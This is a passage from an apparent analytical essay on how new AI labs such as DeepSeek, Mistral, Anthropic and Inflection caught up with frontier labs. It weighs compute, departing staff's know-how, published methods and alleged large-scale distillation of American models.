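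Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations for a single training run, because AI is making research more productive. It is unclear how far this applies to other companies. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than most of its rivals but can't see their data.

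### How a defender of compute can reply

Kaplan's figures count the operations in a training run, and those who think compute decides who catches up can answer that the important spending on compute happens outside that run. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If a lab runs thousands of trials to find a method that halves the compute needed to train its next model, its total compute use still rises.

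The same reply applies to the Sonnet models. Their pretraining loss did not change, but Anthropic may have used more compute for reinforcement learning on each successive model. Epoch AI reported that in early 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic said they could keep increasing this compute at the same rate for only another year or two before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. The loss figures can't show how much of the gain came from better training methods and how much from more training.

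OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* attributes this mostly to the company's long-term investment in both research and compute, and only in small part to automation. OpenAI didn't separate the effects of research and compute, and its researchers may not be able to, since most of what they learned came from experiments, which use compute.

A dispute over Anthropic's speed concerns the same question. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli replied that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test their ideas, and that counting those chips brings AI's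 share below half.

If AI systems take over more of the research, rich labs may gain a further advantage because they can run more copies of the best models. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same. The people a new lab hires might then provide a smaller share of what it needs.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that it doesn't think compute is everything, because it withholds information that would be of little use to rivals if only chips mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that publication could give others a roadmap, and also cited commercial reasons.

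The reply that algorithms need experiments also partly supports the other side, because experiments produce knowledge that departing researchers can remember. A new lab that hires them gets some of the knowledge its rival used compute to produce. We can't tell how much from the spending of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, because few departing researchers have joined Chinese labs. Their spending shows what experiments cost a lab that relies mostly on published work and other companies' models.

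## The view that know-how spreads without anyone changing jobs

A third explanation for why new labs catch up quickly is that the leaders' methods soon become widely known. If so, a departing researcher gives a new lab a head start of a few months at most, because the lab would have learned the same things anyway from papers, other companies' models or gossip. The best evidence is that three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI, appear to employ very few former employees of American frontier labs, yet by most estimates their models trail the best American ones by only three to eight months.

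### Papers, open models and gossip

Labs readily use published methods without hiring the people who developed them. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, and the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), credits outsiders with several of the methods used to build it. One is Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training, which researchers published in 2024. DeepSeek also merged its separate specialist models in mathematics, coding and other fields through on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and learns from how teacher models would have continued them. Academics had proposed this technique, and DeepSeek was using it within months of Thinking Machines writing about it in 2025.

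Papers leave out a lot, but open-weight models fill some of the gaps. Anyone who downloads one can see its design, run it and retrain it, although developers usually keep their training data secret. In November 2023, the eight-month-old Chinese start-up 01.AI reached the top of a ranking of open models. Some of 01.AI's technology came from LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. Its founder, Lee Kai-Fu, replied that it was standard practice to build on open technology and that 01.AI had trained its model from scratch with its own data. But Meta had shown that the design worked, which must have saved 01.AI some testing. Even with open models to build on, Chinese labs still trailed OpenAI, and more than a dozen industry insiders and engineers told the newspaper that China was at least a year behind.

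Gossip can spread know-how that papers and models leave out. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that he often hears good gossip about one AI company from friends at another, and that researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important secrets. He also says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the corrected scaling laws before DeepMind published them. They may have worked these out independently, but either way DeepMind's secret was worth less than it seemed.

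Reasoning models are a counterexample. OpenAI had an early version of its method, known as Q*, by November 2023 and released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Shlegeris heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew about the method. If so, one of the most valuable ideas in the field did not spread through gossip for ten months, and anyone who left OpenAI during that time could have taken it to a competitor.

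### Knowing that something is possible

Once a company shows that something can be done, others know that their own efforts are likely to succeed. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it in 1954.

Several labs released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using much less compute. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculatively guesses 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. An Epoch AI researcher heard that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Even if this rumour is true, it is weak evidence that outsiders can learn as quickly, because Anthropic's staff included many people who had built large models at OpenAI.

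Epoch AI's other example comes from biology. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a competition for predicting the shapes of proteins. About seven months later a small academic team published RoseTTAFold, which did much the same thing. The team knew the broad outline of DeepMind's design, a single network that compared related proteins using attention, the transformer's central mechanism, and predicted the structure directly. It did not know the detailed architecture, the formulas DeepMind used to score errors or its training methods. DeepMind published those the same day RoseTTAFold came out.

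RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match real ones, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Its team probably used about half as much compute, which may explain part of the gap. The rest gives a rough idea of how much the missing details mattered. A good team with an outline came within ten points of DeepMind after seven months of work, and someone who had worked on AlphaFold 2 might have helped it close the remaining gap.

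### How far ahead insiders can see

Shlegeris estimated that a job at a frontier AI company, with access to its private information, would be as useful to him as learning everything roughly 2.5 months earlier than he otherwise would. He considered what insiders know about algorithms, safety work and the abilities of unreleased models. The figure is a personal guess, though it is close to the median view of the AI company staff he asked.

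If the figure also held for building models, a leaver would give a new lab about ten weeks of foresight, which would be worth little if the lab took two years to release its first strong model. But Shlegeris was asking which information would help him make AI go well, and he ranked algorithms and architecture as historically the least important inside knowledge for that. He noted that most of what is known about the risk of misaligned AI doesn't depend on details such as hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before a training run. Those details matter a great deal to someone who has to make the run succeed.

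The estimate probably understates a leaver's value to a new lab for two other reasons. Shlegeris talks to researchers at frontier companies all the time, so a less well-connected outsider would gain more from a job at one. He also estimated only the value of information, while a new lab hires people partly for skills they could not pass on by describing them.

He does make one argument that applies directly to building models. He doubts AI companies have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones even though their developers have less compute and worse data. He adds in a footnote that these developers probably relied heavily on distillation, in which case their algorithms are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

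### What distillation can transfer

In distillation, a lab trains a model on the answers of a rival's model. The new model may solve similar problems, but the lab's staff may still not know how the rival's engineers produced that ability.

Distillation originally meant training a student model to match a teacher model's probabilities for every possible next token. Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal those probabilities, so outsiders train on the text of its answers instead. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo family of open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that AI researchers use such synthetic data every day.

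DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models distilled from it. It trained the smaller models on about 800,000 written examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or some four billion tokens in all. It had pretrained V3, the model R1 is built on, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The table gives the results that Epoch AI collected for distilled models built on Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. AIME is a mathematics competition for American school students.

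| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came within ten points of R1 on both tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on the MATH benchmark. The reduction is probably smaller across a broad range of abilities. Lambert's team used distillation in training Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Other parts of the recipe also contributed, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's effect there. Overall,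 it guesses that distillation improves compute efficiency several-fold.

A lab that distils another model still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to build one of the best reasoning models. Lambert points out that most of the compute in this training goes to generating the model's own attempts at each task, and that a lab can't replace these attempts with another model's answers. A frontier lab can also keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers, in which case rivals can't distil it.

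### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the strongest case for the view that a lab can catch up without people who left frontier labs. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already had thousands of Nvidia chips. In January 2024 DeepSeek published a model that beat Meta's Llama 2 on various benchmarks. It released the larger V2 that May, V3 in December and R1 a month later. It therefore came close to the frontier in about a year and a half, slightly faster than xAI, which took 23 months to release Grok 3. This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's speed, since High-Flyer had been buying chips and hiring engineers before DeepSeek existed.

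Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found career records for 201 of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Of these, 111 had ties only to Chinese institutions. Another 49 had studied or worked at an American institution, 31 of them for just one year. Most of the American institutions were universities. Google is listed once, and OpenAI and Anthropic aren't listed. The Google entry is a current affiliation, so it may refer to someone who went from DeepSeek to Google, or to a different person with the same name.

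Zegart and Johnston took the records from OpenAlex, an automatically compiled catalogue of research, and some of the matches look wrong. The listed affiliations include a children's hospital and a fuel-cell maker. The records list Liang as moving between China and the United States, although by most public accounts he studied and worked in China. Such errors would exaggerate DeepSeek's foreign ties. But the catalogue can also miss ties, because it wouldn't link someone to an American lab where they worked but published nothing. Microsoft runs a large research lab in Beijing, so a career spent entirely in China can still include training at an American company.

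An update from the Hoover Institution (2026) covers 356 authors and seven papers, including the V4 report. Of the 271 whose careers the researchers could trace, 145 had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

But DeepSeek's staff already had research experience. The median author on its first five papers had fewer citations than the median member of the team behind OpenAI's o1 (249 against 338) but a slightly higher h-index, which measures how consistently a researcher's papers are cited. This fits the idea of absorptive capacity. DeepSeek could use what others published because it had hired people who were already good researchers, and a weaker team with the same papers would probably have done worse.

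DeepSeek's final training runs used a modest amount of compute. V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At $2 an hour, that comes to the $5.6 million the company reported. DeepSeek also reported that errors never forced it to restart V3's training from an earlier saved version. Keeping a long run stable is one of the skills that departing staff supposedly carry with them, but DeepSeek seems to have taught itself by training a series of larger and larger models.

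DeepSeek is further behind the frontier than its own benchmark results suggest. In its V4 report, DeepSeek wrote that the model fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, and inferred that it trailed the frontier by about three to six months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 did about as well as models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's broader set it performed more like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

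The difference is clearest on tests whose questions are not public. V4 scored 96% or 97% on three sets of mathematics competition problems, and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of converting software from one programming language to another, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, but it committed to its set of tests before it saw the results, so it can't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. Eight months is probably the better estimate of how far V4 is behind overall.

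### Moonshot and Zhipu

The founders of the other two labs had closer ties to Western research. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot in 2023, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and worked on language models with researchers at Google and Facebook. He left before the first commercial chatbots, and their joint work is public, so he doesn't count as a leaver in the sense that Anthropic's founders do. Zhipu, which also trades as Z.AI, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2019. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor and one of its founders, had been a visiting scholar at Cornell University.

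All three labs have ended up at about the same level. DeepSeek reported that V4 was on a par with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1 on public tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software. If a few well-placed individuals made the difference, the labs would probably be further apart. The labs share published methods, limited access to chips and the same American models to learn from, and these more easily explain their similar results.

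Their short lag may not last. Tang has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### How much of it was distillation

American companies and officials have a different explanation for these labs' speed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) claims that the Chinese labs' rapid advances "depend in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The company attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would yield training data for a reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic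 to it within a day. Also in February, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs, according to Just Security.

In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) and described distillation as the "critical core" of the companies' model development. They alleged that Moonshot had used GPT-4o data to train Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3. They also alleged that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

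China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless the next day. Most of its reply, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), defended distillation as a neutral technique that companies use worldwide. The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American developers have said they distil Chinese models. The ministry has a point, since Thinking Machines distilled Kimi K2.5. But Moonshot, Kimi's developer, releases its model weights openly, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu gave no immediate comment, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

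These labs seem very likely to have used the outputs of American models on a large scale. Anthropic says it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers, and Chinese papers describe the practice openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents, according to NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In one of them, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from o1 to build training data for a Qwen model.

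How much the labs gained from distillation is much less clear. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have reasons to slant their accounts. Anthropic competes with these labs and supports limits on selling chips to China, and the Chinese developers want credit for their own models.

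Lambert has less at stake than either side, and he thinks the Americans exaggerate. In his view, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have more than a negligible effect on V4. That is less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its smaller models. He estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he doubts that this was crucial. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that such data gives a lab an excellent start on reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. These estimates depend on the exchanges that Anthropic detected, and nobody outside the labs knows how many Anthropic missed or how much the Chinese labs took from other American companies.

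The security agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 about seven months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, which DeepSeek kept updating, but then the list can't explain the original releases that startled American companies. Lambert also disputes their account of Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, he wrote that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have been a teacher for K3 or Zhipu's GLM-5.2. He also thinks distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's ability.

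The length of the lag can't settle the dispute. A lab that distills a model has to wait for its release, then collect answers and train on them, so it would always be some months behind. A lab that waited for papers and open models would be about as far behind.

The labs' engineering is more informative, because Claude's answers can't show a rival how to design a network or keep a large training run stable. DeepSeek's V4 can handle a million tokens of text at once. At that length, DeepSeek's own new attention designs cut the computation for each new token to 27% of what its previous model needed. DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that an able team can learn what it needs for pretraining and efficiency from public sources and its own experiments.

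It is much weaker evidence for reasoning, coding and agentic work, the abilities that the Chinese labs are accused of extracting. If they gained those abilities largely through distillation, their success shows that outsiders can copy an ability, not that the know-how behind it is public. The short Chinese lag would then understate what leavers are worth, especially to American start-ups. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that a Western lab can lawfully learn from a Chinese open-weight model, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid it to learn from their models in this way. Someone who already knows how to train those abilities is more valuable to a lab that can't copy them from the best models.

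## Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection: leavers who began with less compute

DeepSeek came close to the frontier with hardly anyone from an American frontier lab. The founders of Anthropic, Mistral and Inflection, by contrast, had built some of the best-known large models, but their new labs began with far fewer chips than the companies they had left. These labs are therefore a good test of whether know-how can make up for a shortage of compute.

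### Rebuilding what the founders had built before

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which led the field. Dario Amodei had been its vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine other OpenAI employees joined them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Several of the group had developed the scaling laws in 2019 and then led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with about 175 billion parameters, according to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In May 2021, a few months after its founding, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million for research that needed a lot of computing power.

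By December 2021, Anthropic had trained seven language models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai et al., 2021) describes a series that starts at 13 million parameters and grows roughly fourfold at each step, up to 52 billion. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens, mostly web pages and books. People who had worked on the scaling laws knew how to plan such a series. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the largest model needed about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, or 40% of what OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

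Anthropic had used OpenAI's GPT-3 method to build smaller models about a year and a half after OpenAI published it. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, describes Anthropic's models as similar to GPT-3, with nothing new in their design or pretraining. Anthropic's new work was turning them into helpful assistants.

Under a year is fast for a company that started from nothing, but private knowledge may explain only some of the speed. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long paper, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs, whose founding team did not come from OpenAI, released a model with 178 billion parameters in August 2021. But AI21 was nearly four years old by then.

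The first version of Claude is better evidence of what the founders brought with them. Anthropic trained it in spring 2022, when the company was about 15 months old and had around 40 staff. That April, it announced that it had raised another $580 million. It used Claude for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. By then, Anthropic said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had shrunk, which implies that in 2022 Claude was ahead of anything the public could use. Anthropic published no scores from spring 2022 to support the claim, and other companies were also holding back their best models. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude, so any lead Claude had over public models was gone by then.

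Mistral's founders repeated earlier work even faster. Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind on Chinchilla, the 2022 model behind the corrected scaling laws. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had led the work on LLaMA at Meta. They founded Mistral in April 2023 and raised €105 million in June, days after hiring their first employees, according to Smith and Lewin (2023), *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral*, published by Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. One investor told Sifted that a key reason for backing the team was how few people had the founders' experience.

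They also brought colleagues. Mistral 7B, the paper on Mistral's first model, lists eighteen authors. Two of them had worked on Chinchilla and four on LLaMA, so a third had already built a large model with at least one of the others. This fits Amodei's point that know-how belongs to groups.

Mistral AI hired its first employee on 5 June 2023 and released Mistral 7B on 27 September, 16 weeks later. Mensch told the investor Elad Gil in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI* that the company had started with no GPUs and trained the model on about 500. According to Sifted, the training run took about 200,000 GPU-hours, or about 17 days on 500 GPUs, so most of the 16 weeks went on other work. The team had to find the chips and, as Mistral AI's *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) explains, rebuild its training software and data pipeline from scratch. The founders had done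 that kind of software and data work before.

In the *mistral.ai strategic memo*, written in 2023 to raise the first round, Mistral AI's founders claimed that their know-how would make training 10 to 100 times as efficient as public methods. At RAND's figure of about a threefold efficiency gain a year, that amounts to a lead of two to four years over everyone who relied on published work.

*Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023) reports that Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, then Meta's newest open model, on every test in the paper. On reasoning it did about as well as a Llama 2 model three times its size. Training it took a little over half as many GPU-hours as the roughly 370,000 Meta used for the 13-billion-parameter model. But Mistral had planned to rent H100s, which are a few times faster than the chips Meta used, and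 if it trained on those, it may have saved no compute. It did gain a small model that could do a larger one's work and cost less to run.

Mistral 7B came out five months after the company was founded, but its performance was about 21 months behind that of DeepMind's Gopher. It scored 60.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was then the standard benchmark, and Mistral itself pointed out that Gopher had passed 60% in 2021. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%. In their memo, the founders had said that their first models would rely on technology the team had already mastered, and Mistral 7B fits that description.

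### Reaching GPT-4's level

Anthropic and Mistral next had to match GPT-4, and their founders had never built a model that capable. This was because GPT-4 came out after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and neither DeepMind nor Meta, where Mistral's founders had worked, had released a model as capable. Inflection was also trying to match GPT-4.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in early 2022 with Karén Simonyan, a DeepMind researcher and co-author of Chinchilla, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. It raised $225 million that year and $1.3 billion in June 2023, from Microsoft, Nvidia and others. Its chatbot, Pi, was meant to be a friendly companion. Inflection had less compute than Google or OpenAI but much more than Mistral, whose founders had planned to reserve 1,536 H100s. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), the company trained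 Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s and was building a cluster of 22,000. Inflection called the model the second most capable in the world, behind GPT-4.

On 7 March 2024, Inflection AI said in *Inflection-2.5* that its new model reached more than 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. Its first model had reached 72% of GPT-4's performance with 4% of the compute.

The 40% figure depends on an estimate of GPT-4's training compute, which OpenAI had never published. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10²⁴, less than Inflection had reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the new model had used at least 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly half of its estimate for GPT-4.

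The 94% figure also makes Inflection-2.5 look closer to GPT-4 than it was. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, VentureBeat reported scores of 86.3 for Inflection-2.5 and 92 for GPT-4. The first score is 94% of the second, but Inflection's model got about 70% more questions wrong. On an American graduate entrance exam in physics, it scored at the 85th percentile of human test-takers, and GPT-4 scored at the 97th.

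Even at face value, the compute saving was not remarkable for March 2024. GPT-4 had been public for a year, and its training had ended 19 months earlier. At RAND's rate of improvement, a lab that only kept up with the field would have needed about a third of GPT-4's compute to match it after one year. Inflection used 40% or more and fell slightly short of GPT-4. Its staff were clearly competent, but these figures aren't evidence that they knew much that other labs didn't.

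Mistral had released its own challenger, Mistral Large, on 26 February. It scored 81.2% on MMLU, according to the Prompt Engineering Guide's *Mistral Large*, and the company called it the second-best model available through an API. Mistral AI's *Au Large* (2024) compared it with GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Gemini Pro, but not with Gemini Ultra, which Google had not yet offered through an API. Epoch AI used the known cost of the training run to estimate its compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's.

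Anthropic overtook it a week later. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% on MMLU against GPT-4's 86.4%, according to Beebom's *Anthropic Announces Claude 3 AI Models; Beats GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra* (2024). On HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, CIO Dive reported 84.9% for Opus and 67% for GPT-4. The programmer Willison (2024) noted in the blog post *4th March 2024* that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release.

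The coding scores overstated Opus's lead over GPT-4. Anthropic had used the figures OpenAI published when it launched GPT-4, and OpenAI had improved the model since then. Three days later Inflection reported a GPT-4 score of 79.3% on a stricter version of the same programming test, taken from a public leaderboard. But later in March Opus also narrowly passed the newer GPT-4 Turbo on an outside test, Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. It is therefore reasonable to say that Anthropic drew level with OpenAI that month, about 38 months after its founding.

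The table compares the three models, using compute figures from Epoch AI. The funding figures include money that investors had promised but not yet paid.

| Model | Release | Months since founding | Lag in months | Training compute (FLOP) | Money raised or promised by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | About €490 million |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | About 38 | 0 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Over $7 billion |
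| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | About 24 | 12 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | About $1.5 billion |

Epoch AI didn't know how much compute Anthropic had used, so it inferred the amount mainly from the model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it did know, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Because the estimate is based on the scores, it can't show how efficiently Anthropic achieved them, and the compute column is not good evidence that Anthropic beat GPT-4 with three-quarters of its compute. The figures for Mistral Large and Inflection-2.5 are more useful for judging efficiency because they are based on cost and on the company's own report, respectively.

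In *8th March 2024*, the programmer Simon Willison counted four models in GPT-4's class, the three in the table and Google's Gemini 1.5, up from none a month earlier. The labs behind them had started at very different times. If the founders' know-how had determined how fast a lab caught up, Anthropic should have reached that class long before Mistral, because it was more than two years older and its founders had worked at OpenAI, which made GPT-4.

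A better explanation is that conditions changed for everyone at about the same time. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 had made investors more willing to fund AI companies, and Nvidia's H100 became widely available during 2023. On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP requires about 7 million H100-hours, or two months on 5,000 chips, and costs $14 million to $21 million. Few start-ups could have afforded that in 2021, but one with a good team could by the end of 2023.

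In January 2024 the Chinese lab Zhipu released GLM-4, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and reported an MMLU score of 81.5%. A month later Mistral reached almost the same score with almost the same compute. Zhipu had few if any people from American frontier labs, so Mistral's founders don't seem to have used compute more efficiently than a capable team without their background.

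Mistral got there sooner. In January 2024 it was ten months old and Zhipu was more than four years old, though only a few companies were training models of this size in Zhipu's first years. The comparison suggests that Mistral's founders saved time in building a team, a data pipeline and a working training system, and raised money quickly. It doesn't support the idea that they had a private training method that gave them a tenfold advantage.

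### Inflection stops

On 19 March 2024, 12 days after the release of Inflection-2.5, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. The remaining company turned to selling AI services to businesses and stopped competing at the frontier.

Inflection had matched Mistral's model and come close to GPT-4, and its chatbot, Pi, had six million monthly users. But the next step would have been very expensive. In November 2023 it had invited recruits to join as "we scale 100x from here". If that meant training compute, the run would have taken 10²⁷ FLOP and cost $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion, roughly everything Inflection had raised. Because it gave Pi away, it had no obvious way to pay for this. The run would also have taken more than three years on its planned cluster of 22,000 chips.

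Inflection could have chosen a cheaper plan, since no lab had to grow a hundredfold at once, and its founders may have had other reasons to leave. Still, its experienced and well-funded team neared the frontier in two years and then could not or would not continue independently.

### Why Mistral's sprint did not become parity

Mistral kept going, and at first it stayed close to the leading labs. In July 2024 it released Mistral Large 2, an open-weight model with 123 billion parameters. Willison, in *Mistral Large 2*, called it the second open model of GPT-4's class in two days, after one from Meta. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2 was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as GPT-4, though it partly inferred that figure from benchmark scores. By then GPT-4 was 16 months old, and Anthropic had released the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June.

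After that the distance grew. Mistral released its next large model, Mistral Large 3, in December 2025, and was by then competing for a place among open models. DeepSeek had released an improved model the day before. On a leaderboard based on users' votes, Mistral Large 3 ranked second among open models that don't reason before answering and sixth among open models that do, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model*.

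Mistral's latest flagship, Large 4, appeared in October 2026. It has 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time, and Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026), a Brazilian report of the launch. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step office tasks, its success rate was 59.9%, up from 6.3% for the previous model. Mistral's charts, which leave out the American models, show it ahead of several Chinese open-weight models on programming and security tests. Gerke, in *Large 4*, an article for the German site Hardwareluxx, notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are well ahead of it in software development. Mistral's founders had told investors that it would offer the best technology within four years. Three and a half years after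 its founding, its models are near the front of the open-weight group but clearly behind the leaders.

The most obvious reason Mistral fell behind is money. Its founders wrote in the memo that competing with OpenAI would later need major investment, and they expected to raise 200 million in the third quarter of 2024 to train models better than GPT-4. Mistral had raised over €1 billion by June 2024, about five times as much and sooner than planned, but its rivals' budgets had grown faster. Early the next year, Fortune (2025) put the latest funding rounds of OpenAI and xAI at about $6 billion each, ten times Mistral's. Mensch told the magazine that "the capital needs are definitely not going down". The German company Aleph Alpha, another European hope, had given up building large language models in September 2024.

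Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip machinery (Sacra, *Mistral*), and €3 billion in September 2026 in a round led by Samsung. Between the two rounds, it borrowed $830 million for a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia chips (Dominguez, 2026, *Mistral raised €105M at seed with 6 employees*). Mistral has raised a little under €6 billion from investors since 2023. Anthropic spent roughly that much in the first half of 2026 on compute that did not serve paying customers.

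The size of the final training run probably matters less than this difference. If each of the 3,800 chips does the work of about two and a half H100s and the run lasted three months, Large 4 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is more than GPT-4 needed and roughly a third of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under. Mistral has enough compute for one run of this size, but not for nearly as many experiments before it or as much reinforcement learning after it.

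A second explanation is that the founders' know-how went out of date. Mistral's founders left DeepMind and Meta in 2023, when labs improved models by making them bigger and using better data, a method the founders knew very well. In the interview with Gil in early 2024, Mensch said that larger models and more data were the only validated way to improve reasoning, and that Mistral had no secret recipe for it. He mentioned search and trial-and-error methods as possibilities, and Lample and Lacroix had worked on related ideas for mathematical proofs at Meta. But OpenAI already had its reasoning method by then. Mistral took nine months after o1 to release its own reasoning model, Magistral, while DeepSeek had taken four.

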